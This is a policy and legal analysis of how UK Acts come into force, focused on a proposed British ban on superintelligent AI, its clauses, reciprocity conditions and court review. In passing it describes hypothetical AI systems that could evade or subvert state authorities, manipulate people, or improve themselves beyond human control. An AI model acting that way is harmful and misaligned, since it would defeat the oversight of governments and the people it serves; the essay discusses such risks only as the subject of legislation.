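Gardiner argued mainly that ministers need flexibility. A fixed period for commencement might stop them from allowing for a change in circumstances, or Parliament might lose a useful law because nobody had settled the details in time. He preferred to decide on time limits case by case, citing the Electronic Communications Act 2000. The Act held a regulatory scheme in reserve in case the industry failed to regulate itself, with a five-year limit on starting it. Self-regulation worked and the scheme lapsed. He added that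 departments already publish an assessment of each Act three to five years after it passes, including reasons for leaving any part out of force. The government had no precise plans for reform.

His argument is good against a short limit with no exceptions. Cranborne's five-year rule would have removed the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 in March 2015, more than a year before ministers were ready to start it, although everyone wanted it. The rule would also have helped governments that wanted to abandon a predecessor's policy. Since a Parliament can last no more than five years, a new government could do nothing for one term and let the Act expire.

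The argument is weaker against a time limit that Parliament can extend. Gardiner himself expected the vast majority of legislation to be in force within a year or two, so ministers would rarely have to ask for more time. When they did, they would have to give reasons, which departments have been reluctant to do since 2010.

More recently, Norton has proposed regular reports, time limits, and moving commencement clauses to the front of bills. He had told the Lords in 2013 that members tend to think their work is done by the time they reach the clauses at the end. Australia and New Zealand already put commencement clauses near the beginning. Moving the clause would take almost no effort, but it would help only if members then objected to open-ended powers.

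### If the Act is waiting for other countries

Nobody in the 2013 debate discussed Acts that depend on a treaty. The table applies three of the rules to four such Acts, assuming a default date twelve months after Royal Assent. The dates under the rules are hypothetical and also assume that Parliament changed nothing else.

| Act | When it really started | Default date | Repeal after five years | Canadian rule |
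|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971 | 1977 | Starts 1972 | Lost in 1976 | No effect |
| Nuclear Material (Offences) Act 1983 | 1991 | Starts 1984 | Lost in 1988 | No effect |
| Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | 1996 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 | Not yet | Starts 1999 | Lost in 2003 | Yearly vote from 2008 |

A default date would have brought three of the four Acts into force before their treaties. For the cargo rules, this would have been a nuisance, because Britain would have applied new liability limits five years before the international protocol took effect. For the test ban, it would have settled a political question, because Britain would have given up nuclear testing in its own law in 1999 whatever other countries did, unless ministers had gone to Parliament within a year to stop it. Supporters of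 a ban might welcome that, but a government would object if it had agreed to the Act only on the understanding that other countries would join.

Cranborne's rule would have removed the same three Acts, including two whose treaties eventually came into force. It would also have given other governments some influence over British law, because a country that wanted an Act to fail could have held up the treaty until the five years ran out.

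The Canadian rule handles these examples best, because ten years is long enough for most treaties and Parliament can extend the period. The rule has been tested on Canada's own test-ban Act, which was passed in 1998, the same year as Britain's, and is the only whole Act on the 2026 list. An official listed the nine missing countries for the Senate committee in November 2025. Duncan told the Senate a fortnight later, "We are simply waiting on others." The committee accepted in its *Second Report* (2025) that waiting for treaties was one of the delays beyond the government's control. The Act has probably needed a vote every year since 2011, and it needed another by 31 December 2026 to avoid repeal.

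Those votes have not brought the treaty any closer, but they have put on the public record which countries are holding up the Act. The text of the British Act, by contrast, does not mention the treaty. Britain could create the same public record with an annual report alone, without the risk of losing the Act.

Parliament could instead tie the start date to the foreign event. About a quarter of the Australian Acts in Zivak's survey tied at least one provision to another law, and a Canadian Act of 2018 had a clause that depended on Britain leaving the European Union. Zivak thinks commencement clauses that depend on treaties should be rare, because the treaty may never take effect. She also wants an official notice when the event happens, since readers can't tell from the Act whether it has.

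In Canada, tying the date to an event also takes a provision outside the wording of the repeal law, which covers only provisions whose start date ministers must fix "by proclamation or order". An Act that depended entirely on a foreign event would never appear on the annual list or need a vote in Parliament to keep it. It could therefore wait longer, and with less scrutiny, than an Act that left the date to a minister.

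A British bill could avoid this by combining a foreign condition with a review date. If the condition had not been met after, say, five years, ministers would have to start the Act anyway, propose its repeal or ask both Houses for more time. The bill would still have to specify what happened if the Houses refused more time or ministers did nothing, and the choice would again be between starting the Act with the condition unmet and losing it.

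## When would the proposed British ban on superintelligence take effect?

The proposed British ban would take effect three months after Royal Assent, whatever other countries had done by then. Clause 40 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets that date for the whole Act, so no minister would have to make a commencement order. However, parts of the Act would have no effect until the Home Secretary made regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for the most important of these. The bill is a long way from Royal Assent because the government opposes it.

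### The bill's progress since September 2026

ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and sees a UK ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, took the bill to the Commons on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists this as a ten-minute rule motion, which gives a backbencher about ten minutes to ask the House for leave to bring in a bill.

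According to Parallel Parliament, the member only has to supply a title and a summary at that stage, and the full text may come later. The House therefore did not vote on ControlAI's clauses. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, calls the measure the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, omitting "Security", but quotes a summary that closely follows the draft's opening words. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the definition of superintelligence with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". Neither difference affects the timing. The version that counts is the one Parliament prints for second reading, and Sobel need not keep every clause of the draft.

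Stan gave the date of the second reading as 13 November. The bill was not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament listed for that day, or the 28 it listed for 4 December, so it appears to be awaiting its first full debate. Few bills of this kind get further without ministers' help, and those that have not passed by the end of the session fall. The Easter Act also began as a private member's bill, but the government at the time wanted it passed.

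On the day Sobel spoke, Burnham's government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to ask the Prime Minister to support the bill. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

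Burnham's own language had become much stronger by 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI able to improve itself without human control would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". He called for an international agreement but did not announce a ban in Britain. Under the agreement, people would be able to step in when AI went wrong, developers would disclose risks, independent experts would check their work and the technology would serve the public. Britain will seek this "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

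### What would start after three months

Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligent (ASI) system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can defeat, evade or subvert the authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition includes no measure of intelligence, threshold of computing power or test score, and a court could apply it without further rules from ministers.

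Clause 7 would make it a crime to work on developing such a system, or on helping to develop one, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. A beneficial purpose or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence to a charge of intentional development. Clause 9 would make it a crime to deploy or operate an ASI system. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to confiscate the model and, in most cases, order its destruction.

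If the bill received Royal Assent on 1 March 2027, for example, these offences would start on 1 June. Ministers would have until the end of August to set up two schemes, one for people who report their own accidental breaches and one to protect whistle-blowers, so the offences could be in force for up to three months without either scheme.

The duty to seek a treaty would start on the same day as the offences. Under clause 32, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. Clause 33 requires the minister to convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting with other governments in each half of the year, and clause 35 requires an annual report to Parliament, the first of which must set out Britain's negotiating aims. The duty is only to try, so a government that negotiated for ten years without result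 would have complied with it, and the ban at home would have applied throughout.

Under clause 38, the ban would also not apply to work a company did wholly abroad, although someone overseas who directed work in Britain could be guilty of an offence.

### What would still wait for regulations

Much of the draft concerns "precursors", its term for steps towards superintelligence. Clause 5 lists four "precursor skills" of AI systems: breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Clause 6 identifies one "precursor accelerant", the automation of AI research, and clause 14 would make intentional work on it a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life. Clause 13 would require developers to take precautions, such as filtering training data, so that their systems do not become materially better at the four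 skills.

The definitions cover a skill or an accelerant only if it is "of a description specified in regulations". Until the Home Secretary makes those regulations, there are no precursor skills or accelerants in law, so clause 14 prohibits nothing.

| Rule in the draft | In operation after three months? | Deadline for ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on developing superintelligence (clause 7) | Yes | None needed |
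| Ban on deploying or operating it (clause 9) | Yes | None needed |
| List of precursor skills (clause 5) | Only with regulations | None |
| Ban on automating AI research (clauses 6 and 14) | Only with regulations | None |
| Precautions for developers (clause 13) | Only with an assessment and regulations | None |
| Emergency directions to developers (clause 29) | Only with the clause 5 regulations | None |
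| Self-reporting and whistle-blowing (clauses 23 and 24) | Only with regulations | Six months from Royal Assent |
| Government emergency plans (clause 34) | Only once ministers write them | Six months from Royal Assent |

The core ban would work without the regulations, but prosecutors would find it much harder to use. They would have to prove that a company was trying to build something that could overcome the British state, or was reckless about the risk, and the company would reply that it was building a useful assistant. Once the regulations existed, work designed to make a system materially better at hacking would count as helping to develop superintelligence. If the work had produced such an improvement, the court would presume a substantial risk on a charge of recklessness. Failure to take the required precautions could be enough to prove that the company was reckless.

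The emergency power in clause 29 would also be unusable until regulations named the precursor skills. It would let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop work when one of those skills approached a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. The separate power to suspend an activity would be available from the start, but only against someone the Home Secretary reasonably believed was breaking the Act or was likely to break it.

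### What "must" adds without a deadline

Under clauses 5, 6 and 13, the Home Secretary "must by regulations" do these things. This is a stronger instruction than the usual commencement power, which a minister only has to consider using. Even a Home Secretary who dislikes the policy has to make the regulations.

Where an Act imposes a duty without a date, a court would normally expect the minister to perform it within a reasonable time. The nearest precedent is the case that the Scottish psychiatric patient won in 2012. A claimant under this bill would have clearer text to rely on, but the Scottish Act set a date and this bill sets none for the duty. A Home Secretary could also point to the six-month deadlines elsewhere in the draft and argue, much as Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned in 1995, that Parliament had deliberately left the timing of the other duties open.

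The length of a reasonable delay would vary from clause to clause. The draft already defines the four skills and the automation of AI research, so the regulations naming them might be a page long. A minister would find it hard to justify taking more than a year to make them.

Clause 13 gives a reluctant minister much more room to delay. Before making regulations on precautions, the Home Secretary must lay an assessment before Parliament. It must explain how each precaution would reduce the risk, and give evidence that together the precautions provide "a reasonable degree of assurance" and do not restrict developers more than necessary. Few experts would find this assessment easy to write. If the Home Secretary could not honestly reach those conclusions, clause 13 would forbid making the regulations, even though it also requires them.

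Clause 20 leaves a further gap in the penalties. It sets the fine for ignoring the precautions at an amount or a percentage of turnover that the Home Secretary "may" prescribe, so there might be no fine even if the precautions were complete. The clause also refers to the wrong subsection of clause 13. Judges can correct such an obvious slip, though they are more careful in criminal law, and Parliament could easily fix it in committee.

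None of these inoperative rules would appear in a count of uncommenced legislation, because clause 40 would bring every section into force on the same day. Editors at the official statute website would therefore have no reason to mark any of them "prospective". A reader would have to search for the missing regulations to find out that clause 14 had no effect.

### Should Britain act first?

Supporters do not claim that a British ban would be enough. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, Sobel accepts that his bill may not by itself produce an international agreement. He argues that it would force the government to face the problem, and that Britain is well placed to lead because it hosted the first AI safety summit and set up the first AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Parallel Parliament records that Lord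 Fairfax put the steps in the same order in the Lords on 8 January 2026, first preventing superintelligence on British soil and then championing an international prohibition.

Another of Sobel's arguments does not depend on what other countries do. He thinks nobody could control a superintelligent system built with methods similar to today's, so it would endanger the country that made it as much as any other. If he is right, Britain would give up nothing worth having by going first. RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, by a former Defence Secretary, likewise treats a ban as necessary for Britain's sovereignty over AI.

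The government made its clearest case against acting alone when it rejected a related proposal. Sobel had put forward an amendment to another bill for an emergency "kill switch", and ControlAI had advised on a 2026 amendment to let ministers shut down data centres in a crisis. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, gives the government's argument that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere.

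Ministers also worry about the economy. One told the Lords in February 2026 that the government would legislate where necessary, without stifling innovation and while keeping the country "globally competitive" (Westminster Brief). In September Lord Wood of Anfield, answering for the Foreign Office, said that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use and that international cooperation mainly means sharing information about what the models can do (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Neither policy would stop a company from building a superintelligent system.

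Some people who want regulation still give priority to a global agreement. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, told Fortune (2026) that this was "not just a U.K. issue" and that global rules must urgently be the goal. When the Lords debated an international moratorium on 29 January 2026, the House heard that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would back a pause if others joined it (Parallel Parliament). A company in that position has reason to welcome a treaty but resist a ban that binds it alone.

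The government is right that a British ban could not protect Britain from a system built in California or Shenzhen. Sobel concedes this, so the disagreement is over whether going first would make a treaty more likely. Neither the Easter Act nor Britain's early ratification of the test-ban treaty won over those whose agreement was needed. Leading by example might work better with AI, because Britain would be restraining a leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain would also have more to lose if the company moved its research abroad.

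The rules most likely to drive AI companies away are the ones that need regulations to take effect. A company could comply with clause 7 today by truthfully saying that it had no plan to build a system able to overpower the state, and by taking reasonable care. It would find it harder to stop improving its models' ability to write and attack software, or to stop using AI to speed up its own research. Burnham described self-improving AI as a tipping point, and clause 14 would make it a crime to work on automating AI research. But a government that feared acting alone could keep that clause from taking effect by delaying the regulations.

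### The American bill and a draft treaty

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill in the United States on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. It would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements, but Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not make the ban or the pause conditional on reaching one.

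Under the American bill, the pause would continue until officials finished writing their rules, so companies would have a strong reason to press them to finish. Under the British bill, the precursor rules would not take effect until the Home Secretary acted, and companies could carry on in the meantime. A British bill could copy the American approach by prohibiting the automation of AI research from the first day and letting ministers relax the prohibition by regulations.

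The American ban might also apply to existing systems sooner. Its definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor would not have to show that the system could overcome a government, although a second part of the definition also covers systems that could.

An international agreement drafted in 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, would instead rely on a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of AI training runs, stop dangerous research and check each other's use of AI chips. The halt in development would have no fixed end date and would last until work could go ahead safely. If Britain joined, it would still need an Act with its own commencement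 clause to enforce the limits at home.

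## Would a ban that waits for other countries bind later governments or stay dormant?

A British ban that waited for other countries would probably stay dormant under any government that opposed it. That government would have to keep open the question of whether to start the Act, but it would rarely have to start it. It might have to start the Act if the commencement clause used "must" instead of "may", or if an earlier government had ratified a treaty.

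The Act analysed here is hypothetical. ControlAI's draft has no reciprocity condition (a term under which a law starts only if other countries adopt matching rules), and nobody appears to have proposed one for a British ban on superintelligence. The nearest British parallel is Demis Hassabis's remark that he would back a pause if others joined it, although Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports no sign that AI companies will pause on their own. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty, under which countries would pause once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. That pause would depend on evidence of danger, not on other countries' laws.

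### Four ways to write the condition

In these specimen clauses, section 1 is the ban itself. The Secretary of State would be the Home Secretary, as in ControlAI's draft.

- Clause A: "This Act comes into force on such day as the Secretary of State may ..."
- Clause B: "The Secretary of State may by regulations appoint a day for this Act to come into force, but only if satisfied that the United States and China each have, and are enforcing, a ban equivalent to section 1."
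- Clause C: "Within 60 days of becoming satisfied that the United States and China each have, and are enforcing, a ban equivalent to section 1, the Secretary of State must by regulations bring this Act into force."
- Clause D: "This Act comes into force on the day on which the Superintelligence Treaty enters into force for the United Kingdom."

| Clause | Who decides | If nobody acts | What a court could order | What a hostile government could do |
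|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: minister may start the Act | Home Secretary | Dormant | Reconsideration, but not commencement | Review the question occasionally and decline |
| B: minister may, if satisfied about foreign bans | Home Secretary | Dormant | Reconsideration, but not commencement | Decline, even if satisfied |
| C: minister must, once satisfied | Home Secretary, but only on whether the test is met | Dormant until the minister is satisfied | A decision on the evidence; commencement once the minister is satisfied | Dispute the evidence |
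| D: treaty starts the Act | The governments that must ratify, including Britain's | Dormant until the treaty takes effect, then starts by itself | No order to ratify; a declaration that the Act is in force once the treaty is | Refuse to ratify |

A later Parliament could repeal or rewrite any of these clauses by an ordinary Act. It could also start the ban itself by replacing the clause with a date.

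Clause A contains no reciprocity condition. Ministers might promise to wait for other countries, as they have over the date of Easter, but they could lawfully start the ban as soon as the Act passed.

Clause B limits only a government that wants the ban. A Home Secretary who supported the ban could not bring it into force until both countries had acted, however urgent the danger seemed. But because the clause uses the word "may", a Home Secretary who opposed the ban could still decline to do so even when satisfied that both countries had acted.

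Clause C removes that choice. The Law Lords said in 1995 that they would need clear words or a time limit before they treated commencement as an enforceable duty, and this clause has both. The difficulty is that the duty arises only once the minister is "satisfied" that the two countries have working bans. A drafter could leave out the minister's judgment, but judges would then have to decide for themselves whether China was enforcing its ban, and they would be badly placed to do it.

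The word "equivalent" would cause nearly as much trouble. The American bill that Sanders and Casar announced defines superintelligence more broadly than ControlAI's draft does. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, compared with up to life in the British draft, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". A Home Secretary could call the bill equivalent because it covers more systems, or not equivalent because its prison terms are shorter. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Until that department was running, a reluctant minister could say that the United States had a ban but was not enforcing it.

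Clause D has a recent precedent. Section 10 of the *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* brought the Act into force on the same day as a treaty between Britain and Rwanda, which was part of a plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. Royal Assent and ratification both came on 25 April 2024, so the Act started at once.

The two governments had signed that treaty the previous December, so Parliament could read it and name it in the Act. Nobody has signed a superintelligence treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is only a proposal, and Burnham's "Manchester Compact" might not include a ban. An Act passed now could only describe the treaty its ban depended on, and somebody would later have to decide whether a signed treaty matched that description.

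### One scenario under all four clauses

Suppose the Act passes in year one and a government hostile to it takes office in year three. In year four the United States enacts a ban. China says it has one too, but other governments disagree about whether Chinese laboratories are obeying it.

Under clause A, the government that passed the Act has two years to start the ban without waiting for any other country. If it doesn't, its opponents inherit the power. The hostile Home Secretary ought to consider the American ban as a new circumstance, but could decide that a ban would still cost Britain too much, and could decide much the same a few years later, leaving the Act dormant.

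Under clause B, the friendly government cannot bring the Act into force during its two years, because neither country has a ban yet. By year four, its successor can decline to do so because it doubts that China is complying, or decline even without that doubt, so the Act again stays dormant.

Clause C constrains the hostile government more, because it can no longer refuse to start the ban on the grounds that it is bad policy. If the intelligence agencies advised that China was enforcing its ban, and the Home Secretary accepted the advice, the 60 days would begin. A government with a reliable majority would probably use them to repeal the Act, since Parliament can legislate quickly (the bill for the December 2019 election passed both Houses in two days). A government without one might have to start a ban it opposed. But if the agencies disagreed about whether China was enforcing its ban, the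 Home Secretary could reasonably remain unsatisfied, and the British ban would stay dormant.

Under clause D, the result depends on whether Britain ratified the treaty before the change of government. If it has not ratified by year three, the new government can keep the British Act from coming into force by continuing to refuse ratification, whatever the United States or China does.

But suppose the friendly government ratified in year two, and the treaty then needed ratification only by the United States and China. If both ratified in year four, the treaty would take effect and the British ban would start with it, without any decision by a British minister. The hostile government could prevent this only by withdrawing Britain's ratification in time, much as Russia did with the test-ban treaty, or by persuading Parliament to change the Act. The dispute about Chinese compliance would not affect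 the start date, because treaties normally take effect when countries ratify them, whether or not they later comply.

The Rwanda Act shows what can happen when a government opposed to an Act inherits it after a treaty has brought it into force. Labour took office in July 2024, ten weeks after the Act came into force, and announced that it would send no asylum seekers to Rwanda. It did not have to repeal the Act first, because the Act made removals easier but did not require ministers to carry them out. EIN's *Government confirms it will repeal Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act* reports that the Home Secretary, responding to a legal challenge from the charity Asylum Aid, confirmed the plan to repeal it. Right to Remain's *The Border Security, Asylum, Immigration Act 2025 is now law* reports that a wider Act on borders and asylum repealed it. That Act became law on 2 December 2025,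 according to the Home Office's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025*.

A ban on superintelligence would be harder to ignore for those seventeen months, because it would create crimes and companies would have to obey it whatever ministers thought. Under clause 11 of ControlAI's draft, the ban would also bind the Crown, so a government that disliked the Act could not lawfully run its own superintelligence project until Parliament repealed it.

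### How closely courts check judgements about other countries

English courts review ministers' decisions about foreign states, but they look mostly at how the minister reached the decision. Two disputes about arms exports show the extent of this review.

The first concerned Saudi Arabia, which was leading a bombing campaign in Yemen. Under the government's criteria, ministers could not license an export if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use it in a serious violation of the laws of war. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) produced hundreds of pages of evidence about past attacks, including the bombing of a funeral hall in October 2016, which killed 132 people, according to the United Nations.

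Officials had examined the reported incidents for patterns of concern, but had not decided whether Saudi Arabia had broken the law. The government's counsel said that exporting states were not courts, and asked how many incidents officials would have to resolve and to what standard of proof.

The Court of Appeal heard part of the case in closed session because much of the government's evidence was secret. In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade*, Etherton, Irwin and Singh (2019) accepted that, broadly, officials had not wrongly discounted the reports from charities and the United Nations, but still ruled against the government. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Sale of arms to Saudi Arabia* (2019) explains, they found the process irrational because ministers could not properly assess the risk of future violations without determining whether there had been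 any in the past.

The 2019 ruling required the government to take its decisions again but left the outcome to ministers. In July 2020 the trade secretary, Liz Truss, told Parliament that the review was complete and that any violations had been "isolated", according to CAAT. The campaigners sued again, and Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down judgment* reports that the High Court dismissed their claim in 2023.

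Judges were more cautious in the second dispute, where ministers relied on national security. In September 2024 the government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, and suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. It exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, which Britain supplies to a spares pool shared by all the countries that fly the jet. The Defence Secretary had advised that cutting off Israel would disrupt the whole programme and have a profound effect on international security.

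Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception. In June 2025 the High Court refused to let any part of the claim proceed. It held that some of the issues were not for a court to decide. On a contested point of international law that touched foreign relations, it thought a judge should ask only whether the government's view was "tenable".

Five months later the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. In *Al-Haq v SSBT*, Lord Justice Dingemans (2025) said it was for the government to decide whether national security outweighed its own assessment of Israel. He did not commit the court to the High Court's view of what judges may decide, and he noted that lawyers should not normally cite rulings that only refuse permission. The case is therefore better evidence of how judges approach such questions than of a settled rule.

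Clauses B and C would give a court a firmer legal basis for review than Al-Haq's claim did. That claim relied largely on treaties that Parliament had not made part of British law, whereas these clauses would put the foreign condition into a British statute, so a judge could hardly refuse to consider it. But the judge would ask only whether a rational Home Secretary could have reached the same view on whether the condition was met. When intelligence about Chinese laboratories is disputed, either view would usually pass that test.

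The wording of the condition could also matter, because English courts are reluctant to rule on whether a foreign state has acted lawfully. They would probably be more comfortable deciding whether China was in fact enforcing a ban than whether it had broken a treaty.

AI companies could also go to court to stop the ban from starting. Under clause B or C, a company could argue that no rational minister could have been satisfied about China. Even after the ban began, someone on trial for breaking it could generally argue that the commencement regulations were invalid. Prosecutors would then have to defend the government's assessment of China before they could prove anything about the defendant. Clause D largely avoids this problem because the date a named treaty takes effect is a matter of record.

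Parliament can also settle a question about a foreign country by passing an Act. Laura Devine's *Safety of Rwanda Act 2024 passes into law* (2024) explains that the Act responded to a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that the Rwanda policy was unlawful because of the risk that Rwanda would send refugees back to danger. Section 2 of the *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* required every decision-maker, including the courts, to "conclusively treat" Rwanda as safe. Parliament could similarly declare that China was enforcing its ban, but that would require a new Act, and the main attraction of a waiting Act is that no further Act should be needed.

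### Refusing to look at the evidence

A minister could not lawfully rule out ever looking at the evidence about foreign bans, but under clauses A and B might not have to reach any conclusion about it. The 1995 and 2022 cases require the minister to consider from time to time whether to bring the Act into force, and leave the timing largely to the minister.

Al-Haq's case suggests how a hostile Home Secretary could go further. The campaigners complained that the government had never properly measured the risk of Israeli violations. Dingemans accepted that it did not need to, because it could conclude that the need for F-35 parts would outweigh the risk, however large. A Home Secretary could similarly decide that Britain had more to gain from the research than from a ban, even if China were obeying its own ban perfectly. That decision would require no findings about China, but it would have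 to be provisional, since a minister who ruled out ever starting the Act would repeat Michael Howard's mistake.

The same reasoning would fail under clause C, where costs and benefits are irrelevant to whether the test is met. A hostile minister might instead avoid being satisfied that the test is met by never asking for a report. A court would probably treat this as an attempt to defeat the Act, as the Supreme Court did when Scottish ministers failed to make regulations for psychiatric patients. The Saudi case also suggests that judges expect a minister to address any question on which the decision logically depends. The court could order the Home Secretary to decide whether the test was met, but it would not order a decision that it was met unless the evidence allowed only one answer.

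Parliament could greatly reduce this problem with a short addition to the Act, requiring the annual report in ControlAI's draft to state, with reasons, whether each named country had an equivalent ban and was enforcing it. The draft already allows the report to have a restricted annex for sensitive material. A minister who refused to assess the other countries' bans would miss a statutory deadline, which is far easier to prove in court than a failure to consider the question.

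### Encouraging the research that the Act would ban

A government hostile to the ban could go beyond leaving it dormant, by subsidising laboratories or setting up its own to build a superintelligent system. The research would be legal because the ban would not be in force. Could the government's support for it still be unlawful, as an obstacle the minister had created to bringing the ban into force?

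Ordinary government support for research would probably not be unlawful. A later government could stop the grants and start the ban, so the option Parliament created would remain open. Ministers would take a greater legal risk if they cited their own investment as the reason for not starting the Act, because Lord Browne-Wilkinson's 1995 rule was aimed at that kind of reasoning. A contract promising companies that no ban would start for twenty years would be even more vulnerable to challenge, since a minister cannot give up a commencement power.

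The clearest case would be a government that succeeded in developing a superintelligent system. A ban on developing one would then have lost most of its purpose, and if the system were as dangerous as the bill's supporters fear, perhaps nobody could enforce the rest. Even Lord Mustill, who dissented in 1995, thought irreversible changes of that sort might be an abuse of power.

Howard's scheme rested on the royal prerogative, but governments usually pay for research under Acts that authorise the spending. A court would be more reluctant to hold that a dormant Act limited a statutory power in force than that it limited the prerogative. A state laboratory would therefore be harder to challenge than Howard's scheme was for the unions.

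A legal challenge would be easier if the start date were already known. In the House of Lords' *ex p Fire Brigades Union* (1995), Browne-Wilkinson imagined that Parliament had fixed the start of the compensation scheme for one year after Royal Assent. He said that dismantling the old scheme during that year would plainly have been improper, because Howard would have known that the new one was about to begin. Clause D could create a similar period, because treaties often take effect some months after the last necessary country ratifies. A minister who launched a superintelligence project in those months would have little defence.

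A government could also keep clause D's ban out of force by refusing to ratify the treaty, and a court would be very unlikely to interfere. Browne-Wilkinson himself gave treaty-making as an example of a prerogative power that the courts might be unable to review. Parliament has slightly more control. Ministers must normally lay a treaty before both Houses before ratifying it, and the Commons can block ratification by repeated votes, but neither House can make an unwilling government ratify.

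### If another country withdraws

The four clauses deal only with how the Act comes into force, so none of them would let ministers suspend the ban after it had started. If Congress repealed the American ban a year later, or China left the treaty, the British ban would continue until Parliament changed it.

A government that wanted lasting reciprocity would need a separate power. In March 2024, the Lords wrote something close to one into the UK Parliament's *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Bill*. Under their version, Rwanda would be a safe country only "when, and so long as" it had put the treaty's arrangements fully in place and was following them in practice. The minister first needed a statement from the treaty's monitoring committee that the arrangements were in place, and then had to consult the committee every three months. If the committee advised that Rwanda was no longer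 keeping to the treaty, the law would stop treating the treaty as implemented until that advice changed. The Commons rejected the scheme, and the Lords eventually gave way.

A drafter could adapt this for clauses B and C, with an independent body deciding whether the foreign bans were real. That would deal with the minister who avoids finding out. But Britain has no body that could decide this. The AI Security Institute evaluates companies' models only on a voluntary basis, as RUSI points out, and it cannot inspect Chinese laboratories without China's consent. The Rwandan committee existed because both governments had agreed to it in a treaty, and an equivalent for AI would probably need one too.

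Automatic suspension would also remove a protection in response to bad news about China. Under the Rwandan scheme, by contrast, bad news from the committee would have made the people the scheme protected safer, because Rwanda would no longer have counted as a safe country. With the ban suspended, British companies could resume dangerous work just as a foreign competitor was doing the same, and whatever they built would still exist when the ban returned.

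A more cautious power would require affirmative approval from both Houses and expire after six months unless they renewed it. It would keep the ban on operating a superintelligent system in force throughout. Ministers could respond if other countries abandoned their bans, but could not end the British ban alone.

### The case for a waiting ban

The best argument for a waiting ban is that some people who would vote against a British ban today might accept a shared one. Ministers object to acting alone, and Hassabis has made his support for a pause conditional on others pausing too. A reciprocity condition answers that objection because British companies would not have to stop until their main foreign competitors had to stop as well.

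Parliament would also do the slow work of settling the definition, the penalties and the inspection powers in advance. If the United States and China then moved quickly, a minister could start the ban with one instrument. Without the Act, supporters would need a government willing to find time for a bill, and the argument over every clause would begin again while other governments waited for Britain.

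A dormant Act can also outlast a government that opposes it. The Rwanda Act was in force, and a legal challenge gave Labour a reason to repeal it. Opponents have much less reason to spend parliamentary time repealing an Act that doesn't yet prohibit anything. The next government could probably still bring the ban into force, as Scottish and Welsh ministers could with the Equality Act's duty on inequality. In the meantime, each Home Secretary would have to reconsider whether to do so, and campaigners could ask every year whether that had happened.

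An Act whose ban waits for other countries need not be wholly dormant. If all of ControlAI's draft waited, so would the clause requiring the Home Secretary to seek a treaty, and nobody would have a duty to bring about the event on which the ban depended. Parliament could bring that clause into force at Royal Assent, along with the provisions for the annual report, the emergency plans and the monitoring of large suppliers of computing power, leaving only the offences to wait for other countries.

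### The case against a waiting ban

A ban that waits for other countries would leave Britain unprotected until they acted. If Sobel is right that a superintelligent system would endanger the country that built it, Britain needs a ban even if no other country has one. Reciprocity makes much less sense for a safety measure than for a sacrifice that a country makes in exchange for the same sacrifice elsewhere. It would also let the United States or China decide whether Britain could have a ban.

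MPs might also settle for a ban that waits for other countries when they could have passed one with a start date. They could tell voters they had banned superintelligence, and ministers could point to the Act, while the laboratories carried on as before. Under clause A or B, the ban's supporters would then have to win an election and persuade the new Home Secretary to act.

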